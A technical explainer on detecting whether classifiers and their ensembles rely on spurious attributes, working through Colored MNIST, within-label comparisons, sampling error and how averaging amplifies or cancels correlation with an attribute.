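# Testing whether an ensemble or its members still rely on a spurious attribute

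## The problem and the standard test case

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, after training on examples labelled with the correct class. A spurious attribute is a known property of the input, such as the colour of an object in a picture, that is correlated with the label in the training data but need not be elsewhere. A classifier that relies on a spurious attribute can be accurate while the correlation holds, but can fail badly when it doesn't. Practitioners often train several classifiers and combine them into an ensemble, which may rely on the attribute to a different degree than its members do.

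### Cows on grass

The usual example of a spurious attribute is the background in photographs of cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed the tags that a commercial image-tagging service returned for three such photographs. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the top tag was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For two seaside photographs, the service returned tags such as "water" and "beach". One of these also got "mammal", but "cow" was not among the top five tags for either. Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) described a thought experiment with two classes, cows photographed mostly in green pastures and camels photographed mostly in deserts. A network can reach a low training error on such data by separating green landscapes from beige ones, and it will then misclassify a cow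 on sand.

The cause is the training objective. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to minimize its average error over all the training data. The model can use any feature that lowers this average, and grass lowers it about as well as horns and hooves do.

Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting waterbirds from landbirds. The background is spurious if the goal is to classify birds by their own features, but not if the goal is to classify them by habitat. Some of these correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water), and others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The survey distinguishes the correlation in the data from a model's use of it,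 and calls that use a shortcut. Data can contain the correlation without the model using it, so the model itself needs checking.

Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review in the training set mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. A model trained on the 4,038 remaining reviews learned to predict a positive verdict from the mention of ambiance. The subject remains relevant for larger systems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a benchmark of spurious correlations for large vision-language models, which take images and text together. It draws on existing multiple-choice questions because a short list of possible answers makes it easier to investigate why a model chose a wrong one.

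### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal it

The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle the available data, hold some of it back from training, and measure accuracy on the part held back. The test data then contain the same correlations as the training data. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but when they removed the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fit the original images equally well (the object's shape, the number of white pixels, and the position), and testing on more images with the same layout could not have shown which rule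 the network used.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes aligned from conflicting examples. An aligned example has the attribute that usually accompanies its label in training, such as a cow on grass. A conflicting example has a different attribute, such as a cow on a beach. The share of conflicting examples in a dataset is its flip rate, p.

In a test set with p = 0.1, a rule that uses only the background is right on every aligned photograph and wrong on every conflicting one, so its accuracy is 90%. A rule that uses only the animal also scores 90% if it errs on one photograph in ten regardless of background. A tester who has recorded the background of each photograph can tell the two rules apart by scoring the conflicting examples separately. But this requires knowing which attribute to record and having conflicting examples, which are scarce when p is small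 and absent from the stars-and-moons images and the filtered reviews.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports a practical version of this problem. Its method uses a model's errors to look for biases. On images of coloured digits, it gave weaker evidence when the audit data shared the model's bias, because there were fewer informative errors. These are misses where the spurious cue is absent and false alarms where it is present.

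More data of the same kind do not help, because the bias from a spurious association remains even with infinitely many data points (Yin, Wang and Blei, 2023, *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogeneous Environments*). It helps to have data in which the strength of the association varies. A dataset with its own strength of association between attribute and label is called an environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the cow example, 80% of the cows in one environment stand in green pastures and 90% of those in another, perhaps because the photographs come from a different country. Cows look like cows in both environments, but their link to grass differs, and shuffling the two sets together destroys the information about that difference.

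Natural environments tend to differ in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of one attribute. Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat. The network misclassified 19.06% of new animal pictures from the training locations and 41.04% of those from locations not used in training. Background probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the error rate still more than doubled, from 8.14% to 19.56%, when they cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background. A new location also brings new lighting and camera angles. To attribute a failure to one attribute, an experimenter needs environments that differ only in that attribute.

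### Building Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built such environments from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and called the result Colored MNIST. Each image goes through four steps.

1. Assign a preliminary label from the digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The outcome is the final label, the one that the classifier has to predict.
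3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with probability p. The value of p is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The order of the steps matters because the colour depends on the noisy label, so it carries information about the label that the digit's shape does not. When the flip in step 2 makes the label disagree with the shape, the colour still agrees with the label at the usual rate.

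A rule that uses only shape can at best recover the preliminary label, which matches the final label with probability 0.75 in every environment because step 2 is always the same. A rule that predicts 1 for red and 0 for green is right whenever the colour code was not flipped, so its accuracy is 1 − p.

| Environment | Flip rate p | Shape alone | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.2 | 75% | 80% |
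| Training | 0.1 | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 0.9 | 75% | 10% |

Colour is the better predictor in both training environments. In the test environment, the correlation is strong but reversed, so a rule based on colour does far worse than the 50% of random guessing. "Aligned" and "conflicting" keep their training meanings there, so 90% of the test images are conflicting.

### What ordinary training does with it

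In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the problem to two bits, one for the shape class and one for the colour, and worked out what ERM learns with unlimited data. The answer depends on the difference between a score and a hard prediction. A score is the number a model assigns to a class, and the hard prediction is the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single number is enough, and Kamath and colleagues used a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other.

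With the two training environments pooled in equal parts, the average flip rate is 0.15. Consider a red digit from 5 to 9. Label 1 requires no label flip and no colour flip, which has weight 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. Label 0 requires both flips, with weight 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. Label 1 therefore has probability 0.944, and on a scale from −1 to +1 the score with the smallest squared error is 2 × 0.944 − 1, or 0.89. The same calculation for the other combinations gives the whole predictor:

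| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 to 9 | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Digit 0 to 4 | 0.31 | −0.89 |

The score depends on both shape and colour, since the numbers change along each row and down each column. But the hard prediction depends on colour alone, because every red digit has a positive score and every green digit a negative one. In the test environment, this classifier is wrong 90% of the time. Its average loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the best rule that uses shape alone and 0.5 for always outputting zero.

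Trained networks come close to this calculation. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that a small network trained with ERM had 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* and got 84.88% and 10.45%, close to the 85% and 10% that a rule using only colour would get. No rule can beat 85% on fresh data from the pooled training environments, so the 87.4% probably reflects some memorised images.

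Colour is the more reliable signal in the pooled data, so even a perfect learner with the ERM objective would use it, and these numbers do not show a defect particular to neural networks. Nam and colleagues used a different dataset, also called Colored MNIST, in which the task is to name the digit and each digit usually comes in its own colour. A rule based on shape could be nearly perfect there. Even so, with 99% of the training images in their digit's usual colour, their network reached only 50.34% on a test set in which colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.41% after training on data without the correlation. When they reversed the task and asked for the colour, the correlated digits did no harm and accuracy was 99.97%. They concluded that an attribute misleads a network when it is easier to learn than the intended one. Accuracy on the digit task also fell as conflicting examples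 became scarcer, from 77.63% with 95% of the training images in the usual colour to 35.34% with 99.5%. Figures from the two datasets are not comparable, and a paper that reports results on Colored MNIST may have used either one.

### Predictors that do without colour

A colour-blind predictor gives the same output when only the colour of the input changes. Arjovsky and colleagues aimed at a related property, invariance, which can be defined without naming the attribute. They split a predictor into a feature extractor and a final classifier that turns the features into a prediction. The predictor is invariant if its final classifier is the best possible one for those features in every environment. For the common measures of error, this means that the expected label for given features is the same in every environment.

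Shape meets the invariance requirement in Colored MNIST, since a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in all three environments. Colour does not, because with balanced classes a red digit has label 1 with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the environment, so no single classifier based on colour can be the best in all of them. Kamath and colleagues note that in the two-bit version only two predictors are invariant across the full range of flip rates, one that uses shape alone and one that always outputs zero. Invariance alone therefore does not make a predictor useful. A model can also ignore colour without being invariant. For example, a model that gives scores of +0.9 and −0.9 according to shape ignores colour, but it is not invariant under squared error, because scores of +0.5 and −0.5 would give a lower error in every environment.

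Training for invariance does not guarantee it. The practical method of Arjovsky and colleagues, a simplified version of their full definition, reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only greyscale images. Kamath and colleagues then found that a small change of settings makes this simplified method fail. With a label flip probability of 0.1 and training flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25, it gives a digit from 5 to 9 a score of 0.96 in red and 0.29 in green. ERM depends less on colour on the same data, with scores of 0.94 and 0.45. Both models' predicted classes depend only on shape, so a tester who looked only at those classes would not detect either model's dependence on colour.

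### From one model to several

An ensemble combines several trained models, called its members. It can average their scores or take a majority vote on the class, and the two methods can disagree. If three members give an image scores of 0.9, −0.2 and −0.2, the average is positive, but two of the three members vote for the negative class.

Ahuja and colleagues trained an ensemble with one member for each training environment, using a procedure modelled on a game, and plotted how strongly the outputs of the ensemble and of each member correlated with colour. Their check raises three questions that apply to any ensemble: whether the ensemble's output follows colour, whether each member's output does, and what more a tester can learn from differences in accuracy between environments, which can be measured without recording any image's colour. The answers depend on what a correlation with colour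 measures, because even a model that uses only shape will agree with colour more often than chance in the training environments, where shape and colour both correlate with the label.

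## What the correlation measures in one model, and how it relates to accuracy gaps

With two classes and two colours, we can use simple algebra to separate how much a model uses colour from how much its predictions agree with colour only because it predicts the label well.

### From accuracy in each cell to accuracy gaps

Label and colour together divide a dataset into four cells. Two contain the aligned examples and two the conflicting ones. Let a be the model's accuracy on aligned examples and c its accuracy on conflicting ones. An environment with flip rate p has a share 1 − p of aligned examples and a share p of conflicting ones, so

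accuracy = (1 − p)a + pc = a − pD,

where D = a − c is the aligned-conflicting gap. If a and c are the same in two environments with flip rates p₁ and p₂, then

accuracy₁ − accuracy₂ = (p₂ − p₁)D.

The accuracy gap between two environments is therefore D times the difference in their flip rates. A rule that uses only colour has D = 1, so its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points between p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 and by 80 points between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, while a rule that uses only shape has D = 0 and loses no accuracy. A tester who knows the flip rates can also calculate D, even from published accuracy tables, by dividing the accuracy gap by the difference in flip rates.

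If the aligned examples form one environment (p = 0) and the conflicting examples form another (p = 1), the accuracy gap between the two is D. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proves a related result for a different measure, the difference in average label between two environments among examples that get the same prediction. For a classifier that uses only the attribute, splitting the data into aligned and conflicting examples maximizes this difference, since every red image has label 1 in the aligned environment and label 0 in the conflicting one.

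All this depends on a and c staying the same across environments. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) gives conditions under which they do. The paper writes a model's average loss as a weighted average of its losses in the four cells. The weights change with the environment, but the losses within the cells do not, provided that images with a given label and attribute have the same distribution everywhere and that label frequencies stay the same. Colored MNIST meets both conditions. A new camera-trap site probably doesn't, because different lighting can lower a and c together. A tester who applied the formula there would then attribute the whole drop to the background.

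### The raw correlation of a colour-blind model

The raw correlation is the correlation of predictions with colour, with no allowance for the label. To calculate it, code label 1 and red as +1, and label 0 and green as −1. If labels and predictions are balanced, meaning that each class makes up half of them, the correlation is the average product of prediction and colour. On aligned examples a correct prediction agrees with the colour, and on conflicting examples a correct prediction disagrees with it. This gives

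raw correlation = (1 − p)(2a − 1) − p(2c − 1),

which can be rearranged as

raw correlation = D + (1 − 2p)(a + c − 1).

The second term is the correlation between label and colour, 1 − 2p, multiplied by a measure of how much better than chance the model is. It does not measure reliance on colour. At p = 0.5, colour and label are unrelated, so the second term is zero and the raw correlation equals D. The table gives the raw correlation of three models at four flip rates.

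| Model | a | c | D | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Colour alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape, mixed with the opposite of colour | 0.56 | 0.81 | −0.26 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.56 |

The model in the first row is colour-blind, but its raw correlation is well above zero in both training environments and well below zero in the test environment. A tester who expected zero would wrongly reject it. The right baseline is 0.5 × (1 − 2p) for a colour-blind model with 75% accuracy and 1 − 2p for a perfect classifier.

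The model in the last row follows the digit's shape on about 74% of images and predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests on the other 26%. At p = 0.15, the average of the two training environments, its raw correlation is zero because the contribution of the shape-based predictions cancels that of the reversed colour. So a raw correlation of zero in the training data is evidence of reliance on colour, unless the model is no better than chance. This model would also look good in the usual test environment, p = 0.9, where its accuracy is 79%. That is higher than the 75% that shape alone allows, because the reversed use of colour helps there.

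Makar and D'Amour prove the general version of the baseline result. Among predictors whose average loss is the same however the label and attribute are linked, the best one still correlates with the attribute in every environment except the one where label and attribute are independent. They also trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a public collection, with the patient's sex as the spurious attribute, and it made the mistake in the table's last row. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy ones were men, a flip rate of 0.1. They tested the network on six samples with flip rates from 0.05 to 0.9.

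An ordinary network ranked patients best at the training flip rate and got much worse as the association between sex and diagnosis weakened and reversed. Makar and D'Amour trained another network with a penalty on any difference between its outputs for women and men, without accounting for diagnosis. The penalty lowered the raw association between sex and the network's outputs by making the network use sex in the opposite direction. Its average predictions for the two sexes were closer to equal than those of a network trained with a better-designed penalty, but its loss varied more across the six samples.

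### Comparing predictions within each label

The remedy is to compare red and green images that have the same label. Among images with label 1, the first difference is the share of red images that the model assigns to class 1 minus the share of green images that it assigns to class 1. The second difference is the same quantity among images with label 0. For a colour-blind model on Colored MNIST, both differences are zero at any flip rate, because colour is independent of shape within each label. With balanced labels, the average of the two differences is exactly D.

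Fairness researchers make the same comparison with sex or race as the attribute. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) called the criterion equalized odds, which requires prediction and attribute to be independent given the true outcome. With two classes, this means both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. They proposed it as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions regardless of the outcome, and therefore a raw correlation of zero. They objected that demographic parity rules out even the perfect predictor whenever outcome and attribute are correlated.

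A third fairness criterion, which *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists as sufficiency, would give a wrong answer here. It requires the true outcome to be independent of the attribute, given the prediction. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, a rule that uses only shape fails this criterion because it gives the same prediction to red and green digits from 5 to 9, but the red ones have label 1 with probability 0.94 and the green ones with probability 0.35. The scores that ERM learns pass because they account for everything colour reveals about the label.

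Splitting accuracy by colour alone is also misleading, because a model that ignores colour can still show a gap. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) expresses the accuracy gap between two subpopulations in terms of how strongly they correlate with the label and the difference between the model's true positive and true negative rates. Suppose a colour-blind model is right on 90% of images with label 1 and 60% of those with label 0. At p = 0.1, most red images have label 1 and most green ones have label 0, so the model is right on 87% of red images and 63% of green ones.

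When the label or the attribute is a continuous quantity, there are no cells to compare, and a partial correlation can take their place. This is the correlation that remains between prediction and attribute after subtracting from each the part that the label predicts linearly. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) introduced it as a fairness measure alongside the plain correlation. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) has a similar motive for a condition on variances and covariances only: learning a classifier under full equalized odds is computationally hard, while the relaxed condition makes the problem tractable for linear predictors. In the balanced two-colour case the partial correlation works out as

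partial correlation = D × √[p(1 − p) / (A(1 − A))],

where A is the accuracy in that environment. It has the same sign as D and is zero when D is zero, but its size depends on the environment. For the model in the table's last row it is −0.19 at p = 0.15 and −0.28 at p = 0.5, although the model has not changed. D is therefore easier to compare across environments.

With balanced labels and predictions, a tester who has only summary figures can recover D by subtracting (1 − 2p)(2A − 1) from the raw correlation and dividing the result by 4p(1 − p). A tester can also reweight the examples so that label and colour are independent, as Makar and D'Amour did in their better-designed penalty. The raw correlation in the reweighted data is then D. At p = 0.1, each aligned example gets a weight of 0.56 and each conflicting one a weight of 5.

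Both D and the partial correlation average over labels, so opposite effects on the two labels can cancel. For example, a model might have 90% accuracy on red images and 70% on green ones, whatever the label. Its accuracy is then 80% on both aligned and conflicting examples, so D is zero and overall accuracy is the same at every flip rate. But the model responds to colour, and it fails equalized odds, with differences of +0.2 for label 1 and −0.2 for label 0. Makar and D'Amour avoid this problem by reporting the larger of the two differences in absolute value. A tester who can build environments could also use different flip rates for the two labels, which would make the effect visible in overall accuracy.

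### When the comparison within labels is the right one

Comparing predictions within each label is not correct for every dataset. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a predictor as counterfactually invariant if changing only the attribute would leave its output the same. A colour-blind model is one example, with colour as the attribute. Ordinary data doesn't show the same example with two values of the attribute, so the paper works out what invariance implies for the data we do observe. If the label is a cause of the input, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of the attribute within each label.

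Their contrasting example is predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, where the review's sentiment should not matter. Here the text is a cause of the votes. Sentiment may correlate with votes because of the type of product, for instance if books get more positive reviews and book buyers also vote more often. An invariant predictor then has zero raw correlation with sentiment. Among reviews with the same number of votes, its predictions can still correlate with sentiment, because two separate influences on an outcome generally become correlated once the outcome is fixed. The raw correlation is therefore the right check for those data, and comparing within labels could lead someone to reject a good model.

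For this purpose, Colored MNIST belongs in the same group as the film reviews because the colour depends on the digit's shape only through the label, even though the labels come from the digits.

Even the right comparison can reveal that a model relies on colour, but it cannot confirm that a model ignores it. Suppose a model predicts class 1 only for red digits with thick strokes and green digits with thin strokes, and that half the images of each label and colour have thick strokes. Within each label, it assigns half the red images and half the green ones to class 1, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. Yet recolouring any image would change its prediction. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that invariance implies this conditional independence, but that a model can satisfy the independence and still be arbitrarily far from invariant. Hardt and colleagues reached a similar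 conclusion about every test that uses only the joint distribution of predictions, attributes and outcomes. Such tests, which include accuracy gaps, raw correlations and partial correlations, cannot distinguish causal structures that produce the same joint distribution.

### Scores, probabilities and hard predictions

D compares hard predictions, but a tester can make the same comparisons with scores. On a scale from −1 to +1, the equivalent of D is half the difference in average score between red and green images with the same label. This value can be well below or above D. The ERM predictor for Colored MNIST has a D of 1 but a score-based value of 0.60, while the simplified invariance method that Kamath and colleagues analysed has a D of 0 and a score-based value of about a third.

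The scale of the scores also matters. A network usually produces an unbounded score, which a logistic function converts to a probability. Suppose that red adds 1 to this score and green subtracts 1. For an ambiguous digit with a score of 0 before colour is added, the probabilities of class 1 are 0.73 in red and 0.27 in green. For a clear digit with a score of 4, they are 0.993 and 0.953. Colour shifts the score equally for both digits, but it shifts the probability about eleven times as much for the ambiguous digit and changes the predicted class only for that digit. A reported correlation with colour is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states whether it used scores, probabilities or predicted classes.

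Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies equalized odds, so does any hard prediction made by applying a cut-off to it. To satisfy equalized odds, the score must have the same distribution for both colours within each label, and equal averages are not enough. If all red images with label 1 get a probability of 0.6, while half of the green ones get 0.9 and half get 0.3, the averages are equal. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies all the red images correctly and only half of the green ones.

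### Sampling error

A tester has only estimates of a and c, and the two ways of finding D differ greatly in precision. If the two training environments, with p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, have 30,000 images each and the model's accuracy is near 75% throughout, the standard error of each accuracy (the typical size of its random error) is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 30,000) = 0.0025. The standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is 0.0035. Estimating D from this difference means dividing it by the difference in flip rates, 0.1, which raises the standard error to 0.035. A 95% interval for D is then about ±0.07, so the tester could not clearly distinguish a model with D = 0.05 from a colour-blind one.

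If the colours are recorded, the tester can pool the two environments and compare 51,000 aligned images with 9,000 conflicting ones, which reduces the standard error to 0.005. Reaching that precision from the accuracy gap would take about 50 times as many images. The tester could instead use environments that are further apart. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 and no extra images, the estimate of D from the accuracy gap has a standard error of 0.0044.

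More data does not correct a wrong baseline. On the 60,000 pooled images, a model with 75% accuracy has a raw correlation of 0.35 (standard error 0.004), which is highly significant even though the model ignores colour.

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, reasoning that the joint distribution is easy to estimate when attribute and outcome are reasonably well balanced. It is harder to estimate when the conflicting cell is rare. At p = 0.01, a test set of 10,000 images has only 100 conflicting ones, and the standard error of c alone is 0.043. Makar and D'Amour had this problem during training. One of their penalties compared women and men within each diagnosis, but each batch of 64 X-rays contained on average only about two men with pneumonia. The estimates were unstable, and the network still relied somewhat on sex, although in theory the penalty should have prevented this. The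 reweighted penalty, which does not divide the batch by diagnosis, worked better.

These standard errors measure only the variation from the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from a different random start can also change a and c. The test images should be new to the model. For example, a network that follows colour but has memorised one in six of the conflicting training images has D = 0.83 on the training images and D = 1 on new ones.

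### How much error the reliance causes

D measures how strongly accuracy depends on the agreement between colour and label, but a tester may also want to know how much error the use of colour adds. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give an exact answer for squared error under one condition. They trained a model to predict, from measured features of a numerical optimization problem, which of two search algorithms would do better on it. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order does not affect the result, but it does change 23 of the 59 features. On stretched problems the model's R², the share of the variation in results that it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to the 36 unaffected features kept an R² of 0.45. When they allowed for the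 choice of the 24 test functions, the fall persisted but the restricted model's advantage became uncertain.

Their decomposition splits the input into a core part, such as shape, and a spurious part, such as colour. Let h be the model's output and y the target, and let h̄ be the average output over all values of the spurious part for a given core part. All averages refer to the deployment data. Then

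E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model gave its average output whatever the colour. The second is the variation in output that colour causes. Writing h − y as (h − h̄) + (h̄ − y), squaring it and taking the expectation gives these two terms plus a cross term, 2E[(h − h̄)(h̄ − y)]. The cross term is zero if the spurious part is independent of the target given the core part, because for each core part the deviations h − h̄ then average to zero and are unrelated to y.

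Colored MNIST meets this condition only at p = 0.5. There the ERM predictor has a loss of 0.576, measured as half the squared error, as before. Of this, 0.397 is the loss of the colour-averaged predictor and 0.179 comes from the variation caused by colour. Removing the reliance on colour would remove about a third of the loss. The remaining loss would still be slightly above 0.375, the loss of the best rule based on shape, because the averaged scores are too close to zero.

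In the usual test environment, with p = 0.9, the condition does not hold. The same two terms add up to 0.626, but the actual loss is 0.985. The remaining 0.359 is the cross term, which arises because colour carries information about the label there and the model uses it in the wrong direction. In the training environments the cross term is negative because colour helps. Tanaka and colleagues similarly note that, in their own data, the features that change under stretching also carry some information that remains valid, so the decomposition applies only to the part that loses its relation to the target.

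The variation term squares each deviation, so deviations on different images cannot cancel as they can in D. The model that follows colour on thick digits and reverses it on thin ones has D = 0, but at p = 0.5 each of its outputs is +1 or −1, one unit away from its colour-averaged output of zero. Measuring this variation directly requires the model's output for the same digit in both colours.

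## How averaging changes the correlation

When an ensemble averages its members' scores, its correlation with colour is generally not the average of their correlations. It can be zero even when every member's score is correlated with colour, and it can be higher than any member's.

### The formula

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. If both colours are equally common, colour (coded ±1 as before) has a standard deviation of 1. Let sᵢ be the standard deviation of member i's scores across images, and let rᵢ be the correlation of those scores with colour. The member's covariance with colour is then rᵢsᵢ. Averaging the members' scores also averages their covariances with colour, so the ensemble's covariance with colour is the mean of the rᵢsᵢ.

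The ensemble's spread depends on how much the members agree. Christidis, Van Aelst and Zamar (2026), in *Objective-Driven Ensembles*, write the variance of an average of M predictors as

variance of the average = V/M + (M − 1)C/M,

where V is the members' average variance and C is the average covariance between pairs of them. As M grows, the first term vanishes and only the variation that members share remains. Dividing the ensemble's covariance with colour by its spread gives

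correlation of the average = Σ rᵢsᵢ / √(Σ sᵢ² + Σ qᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ),

where qᵢⱼ is the correlation between the scores of members i and j, and the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different members. If every member has the same spread, this simplifies to

correlation of the average = r × √[M / (1 + (M − 1)q)],

where r is the members' mean correlation with colour and q is their mean correlation with each other.

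The formula is an old one in the study of expert judgement. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit it to a 1978 paper by Hogarth, who asked how many experts a decision maker should consult. In his problem the outside variable is the truth, so a higher correlation is better. The arithmetic is the same when the outside variable is an attribute that the ensemble should ignore.

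### Amplification

Suppose each member has a correlation of 0.3 with colour. The table gives the correlation of their average for three levels of agreement between members.

| Mean correlation between members (q) | 1 member | 10 members | 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In the top row, the members' scores are correlated only through their shared response to colour, so q is 0.3², or 0.09. The rest of each score is independent noise, which averages out in a large enough ensemble and leaves only the response to colour. In the bottom row, the members are near copies of one another, so averaging barely changes the correlation. The fraction under the square root is the number of independent members whose average would have the same variance as the average of the M correlated ones.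 For ten members, it is 3.6 at q = 0.2 and 1.1 at q = 0.9.

Yaniv and colleagues (2012), in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, describe a person's estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging people's estimates reduces the random error but leaves any bias they share. A shared response to colour behaves like that bias. With ten members at q = 0.2 and a spread of 1 each, red images score on average 0.6 higher than green ones for both the members and the ensemble. The correlation rises only because averaging reduces the spread from 1 to 0.53.

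Human experts often agree too closely for averaging to amplify a correlation much. Broomell and Budescu cite a mean correlation of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. They also cite values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. At q = 0.6, averaging thirteen members multiplies their correlation with any outside variable by only 1.26.

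Averaging can amplify the raw correlation with colour even when no member uses colour, which can mislead a tester who relies on that correlation. Suppose that each of ten members outputs +1 or −1 and follows the digit's shape on 80% of Colored MNIST images, with errors independent across members. At a flip rate of 0.1, shape has a correlation of 0.4 with colour, so each member has a raw correlation of 0.24. The members' correlation with each other is 0.36, and the formula gives 0.37 for their average. The ensemble seems to depend on colour more than any member does, but its correlation is higher only because the average follows shape more closely. Comparing red and green images within each label avoids this error because the difference in average score is zero for every member, and therefore for the ensemble.

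### Cancellation and unequal spreads

If two members have equal spreads and correlations of +0.6 and −0.6 with colour, their average has zero correlation with colour. This holds for any correlation q between the members except −1, where the average is constant and its correlation with colour is undefined. The game-based training of Ahuja and colleagues can produce members that oppose each other in this way.

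The members' uses of colour cancel on average only if their within-label differences in score between colours sum to zero. Making their raw correlations with colour in a training environment sum to zero is the wrong target, for the same reason as with a single model.

Whether the members' colour effects cancel can also depend on whether the ensemble averages raw scores or probabilities. For example, one member might give a clear digit a raw score of 4, plus 1 if the digit is red and minus 1 if it is green. The other member's score depends only on colour, and is −1 for red and +1 for green. The average raw score is then 2 in either colour. But many ensembles convert each member's score to a probability before averaging. The two members' probabilities of class 1 are 0.993 and 0.269 for the red digit, and 0.953 and 0.731 for the green one. These average to 0.63 and 0.84, so the ensemble's output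 still depends on colour.

Equal and opposite correlations also do not cancel when the spreads differ. If the member at +0.6 has three times the spread of the member at −0.6, and they share nothing except colour, their average has a correlation of +0.43. In an average of raw scores, a network whose scores run from −30 to 30 will dominate one whose scores run from −3 to 3, even if both predict the same classes. Psychometricians face the same problem when they combine tests. Mosier (1943), in *On the Reliability of a Weighted Composite*, derived the reliability of a combined score from the components' weights, spreads, reliabilities and intercorrelations.

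Research on hiring gives an example with real data, in which the attribute is minority group membership and the ensemble members are tests. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2008), in *Validity and adverse impact potential of predictor composite formation*, combined a cognitive ability test with a structured interview. For an employer who hires the top 10%, they calculated an impact ratio, the hiring rate of minority applicants divided by that of majority applicants. The ratio was 0.23 for the ability test alone and 0.27 for the combination with the weights that best predicted job performance. Weights of 0.2 on the test and 0.8 on the interview raised it to 0.43. These weights lowered the correlation with job performance from 0.61 to 0.55, still above the 0.51 of the ability test alone. Both combinations had the same components, so the difference between them comes only from the weights. An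 unweighted average of networks can also be unintentionally weighted, because networks whose outputs have a larger spread influence it more.

### Correlation and effect

The recolouring effect is the change in a model's output when only the colour of the input changes. On each image, the recolouring effect of an ensemble that averages scores is the mean of its members' effects, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. The ensemble's effect therefore cannot exceed the largest effect among its members, even when its correlation with colour is higher than every member's.

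Christidis and colleagues give a two-variable example that shows how much correlation and effect can differ. The target is Y = βX₁ + noise with variance σ². X₂ has nothing to do with Y, but happens to be almost perfectly correlated with X₁ in the training sample. A model that uses only X₂ therefore fits the training data about as well as one that uses only X₁, and both have a coefficient close to β. On new data, X₁ and X₂ are independent with variance 1. Excess error is the squared error beyond the unavoidable σ².

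| Predictor | Coefficient on X₂ | Correlation with X₂ | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model using X₂ | β | 1 | 2β² |
| Average of the two | β/2 | 0.71 | β²/2 |

With r = 0.5, M = 2 and q = 0, the formula gives a correlation of 0.71. The average keeps half of the bad model's coefficient on X₂ and a quarter of its excess error, so reading 0.71 as the share of the bad model's reliance that remains would overstate it.

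If X₁ and X₂ are nearly identical in the training sample, a procedure that picks whichever correlates better with Y there will be wrong about half the time. Its expected excess error is then β², and averaging the two models halves this. But the average is still worse than the model that uses X₁, so a tester who could identify that model should keep it and discard the other.

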